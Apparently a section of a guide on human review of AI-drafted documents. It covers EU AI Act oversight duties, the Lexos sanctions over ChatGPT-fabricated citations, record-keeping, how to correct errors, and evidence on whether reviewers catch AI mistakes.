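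Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include helping judges, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and some police work. Drafting an analyst's memo on a company's loan would not normally count as high-risk.

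The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in such uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a deployer should confirm which date is in force.

### How one court divided responsibility

Sandeep Seth, the lawyer who used ChatGPT in *Lexos*, asked it to act as a judge and write an order denying the other side's motion, with supporting case law. ChatGPT supplied authorities that suited his client's argument. One brief contained eleven sets of errors, including a nonexistent case, invented quotations and real decisions that did not support the argument. Three of the errors also appeared in the second brief.

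Judge Julie Robinson found that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11, because a signer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry. She publicly admonished all of them and set further penalties according to what each had done.

| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth, co-counsel | Used ChatGPT without checking its output or telling the others | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in the court, a report to state disciplinary authorities, and a certificate of new checking procedures |
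| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer | Never looked at either brief | $3,000 fine and a certificate of new procedures at the firm he managed |
| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel | Reviewed neither brief and was on holiday when they were filed | $3,000 fine |
| David Cooper, local counsel | Read both briefs but checked no citations | $1,000 fine |
| Michael Doell, associate | Drafted other sections and made minor edits | None |

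Joe and Kula pointed out that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to think Seth had used it. Robinson did not accept this as an excuse, because a ban without training, enforcement or verification could not ensure accurate filings, and it did not apply to lawyers from other firms. She also rejected Seth's promise never again to use AI to find cases, because it did not address checking. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, by contrast, the court did not fine the firm, which had a policy that required verification.

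Cooper's fine was lower partly because he accepted that he had a duty to check. His firm also adopted a verification policy, and he decided not to act as local counsel for out-of-state lawyers for a year. Doell avoided a fine because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". They had asked him to edit the work of a lawyer with 30 years' experience, but not to review its substance.

Robinson observed that the lawyers who had not read the briefs could have declined to sign them. A team can avoid signing unread work by naming a checker for every section beforehand. A junior checker needs enough time and explicit authority to question a senior colleague's work.

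### Which records to keep

To find out how an error entered a document, an organisation needs these records:

- the full prompt, including any standing instructions and the template
- the output exactly as the model produced it
- the model's name, version and settings, with the date
- the version of each source document that the system used, and any passages its search returned
- the reviewer's name and decision on each claim
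- the final document, with every change made after the review

FINRA's list covers prompts, outputs and model versions. Source versions matter too, because a later amendment to a loan agreement can make a correct entry look wrong. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to retain the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

The other side in a lawsuit may be able to demand records of exchanges with a language model. *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* was a Delaware dispute over a payment of up to $250 million to the sellers of a video game studio. The buyer's chief executive had asked ChatGPT about ways to avoid paying, and the exchanges became evidence. The order in *Lexos* quotes part of Seth's prompt. Records held by an AI provider may also fall outside the confidentiality that normally protects lawyers' work, as *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* warns,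 and could be open to subpoenas and search warrants.

Keeping no records is risky. A court may penalise a party that expects a lawsuit and then destroys relevant evidence. An organisation without records may also be unable to explain its own document, or may explain it wrongly, as West Midlands Police did twice.

An organisation should set a retention period for each type of document in advance, and suspend deletion as soon as a dispute seems likely. Staff should use the organisation's approved accounts, since records in personal accounts are hard to find and control, and should write prompts and review notes on the assumption that an opponent may read them. A useful note records the correction and the reason for it, such as "A-41 does not support 'close to default'; removed", without speculating about who was careless.

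### What to do after an error

1. Recheck the substance of the claim as well as its citation, then check every conclusion that relied on it.
2. Tell everyone who relied on the document. The notice should state what was wrong, whether AI produced it and which conclusions change. In *Lexos*, the lawyers asked to correct their brief eight days after the other side exposed the errors. But nothing in the docket entries pointed to possible misconduct, so the judge learned of the problem only months later, when she read the motion.
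3. Correct the error without trying to improve the rest of the document. The *Lexos* lawyers' proposed correction also added new text and a new citation. Robinson refused them a "do-over" and let them only remove the false material, which left three case citations in the brief.
4. Search for the same error elsewhere. The false quotations in the second *Lexos* brief had come from the first. With good records, an organisation can find every document that used the same prompt, template, model version or source.
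5. Find out why the review missed the error, and add the case to the system's tests.

Suppose a credit officer discovers that a memo left out the lenders' power to lift the cap. The analyst should reopen the agreement, correct the memo and tell everyone who used it. The bank should then check every other loan for which the same form recorded "none found" under exceptions, because the form may have caused the error.

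### Whether review becomes a formality

Critics can point to strong evidence that human review often fails, even without AI. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on each default judgment case and must verify more than a dozen requirements, which leaves at most 20 seconds per requirement. The court granted all 92 requests in one sample, although Worledge and colleagues found defects in six that should have prevented judgment.

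A thorough review would take much longer. The researchers' assistants took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. At that rate, the 30,000 requests that the court may receive in a year would take about 7,050 hours instead of 2,000.

Publicity about fake cases may also draw attention away from less obvious errors. David Howorth, a director at the contract software company Avvoka, calls invented citations the most obvious kind of AI error, because a cited rule either exists or it doesn't (Law Gazette, 2026). A reviewer who looks up every case name may feel thorough and still approve an unsupported causal claim or characterisation.

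Even careful reviewers miss errors. Suppose a memo has three false claims and the reviewer has an 80 percent chance of catching each, close to the best rate in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all three is about 51 percent (0.8³). People who read an AI explanation caught errors at a rate of 40 percent, which would lower the chance of catching all three to about 6 percent.

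The same experiments also support keeping human review. People who saw matching paragraphs caught about twice as many wrong answers as those who saw an explanation, and took only about eight seconds longer per answer. In the default judgment study, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers can therefore help when they can see the evidence and have enough time to read it.

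An organisation can test whether its review has become a formality. If 37 percent of a system's memos contain a false claim, as in one of Gong and colleagues' results, the chance that ten independent memos contain none is about 1 percent. A reviewer who approves ten such memos in a row without a correction is probably not checking them properly. Managers can also plant known errors in drafts and count how many the reviewer finds, though *Counting the Bandages* warns that this can overstate how well reviewers detect errors.

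The objection therefore justifies using other safeguards alongside review, but not abandoning review. An organisation that doesn't have time to check the claims that software can't verify should give the system a narrower task.
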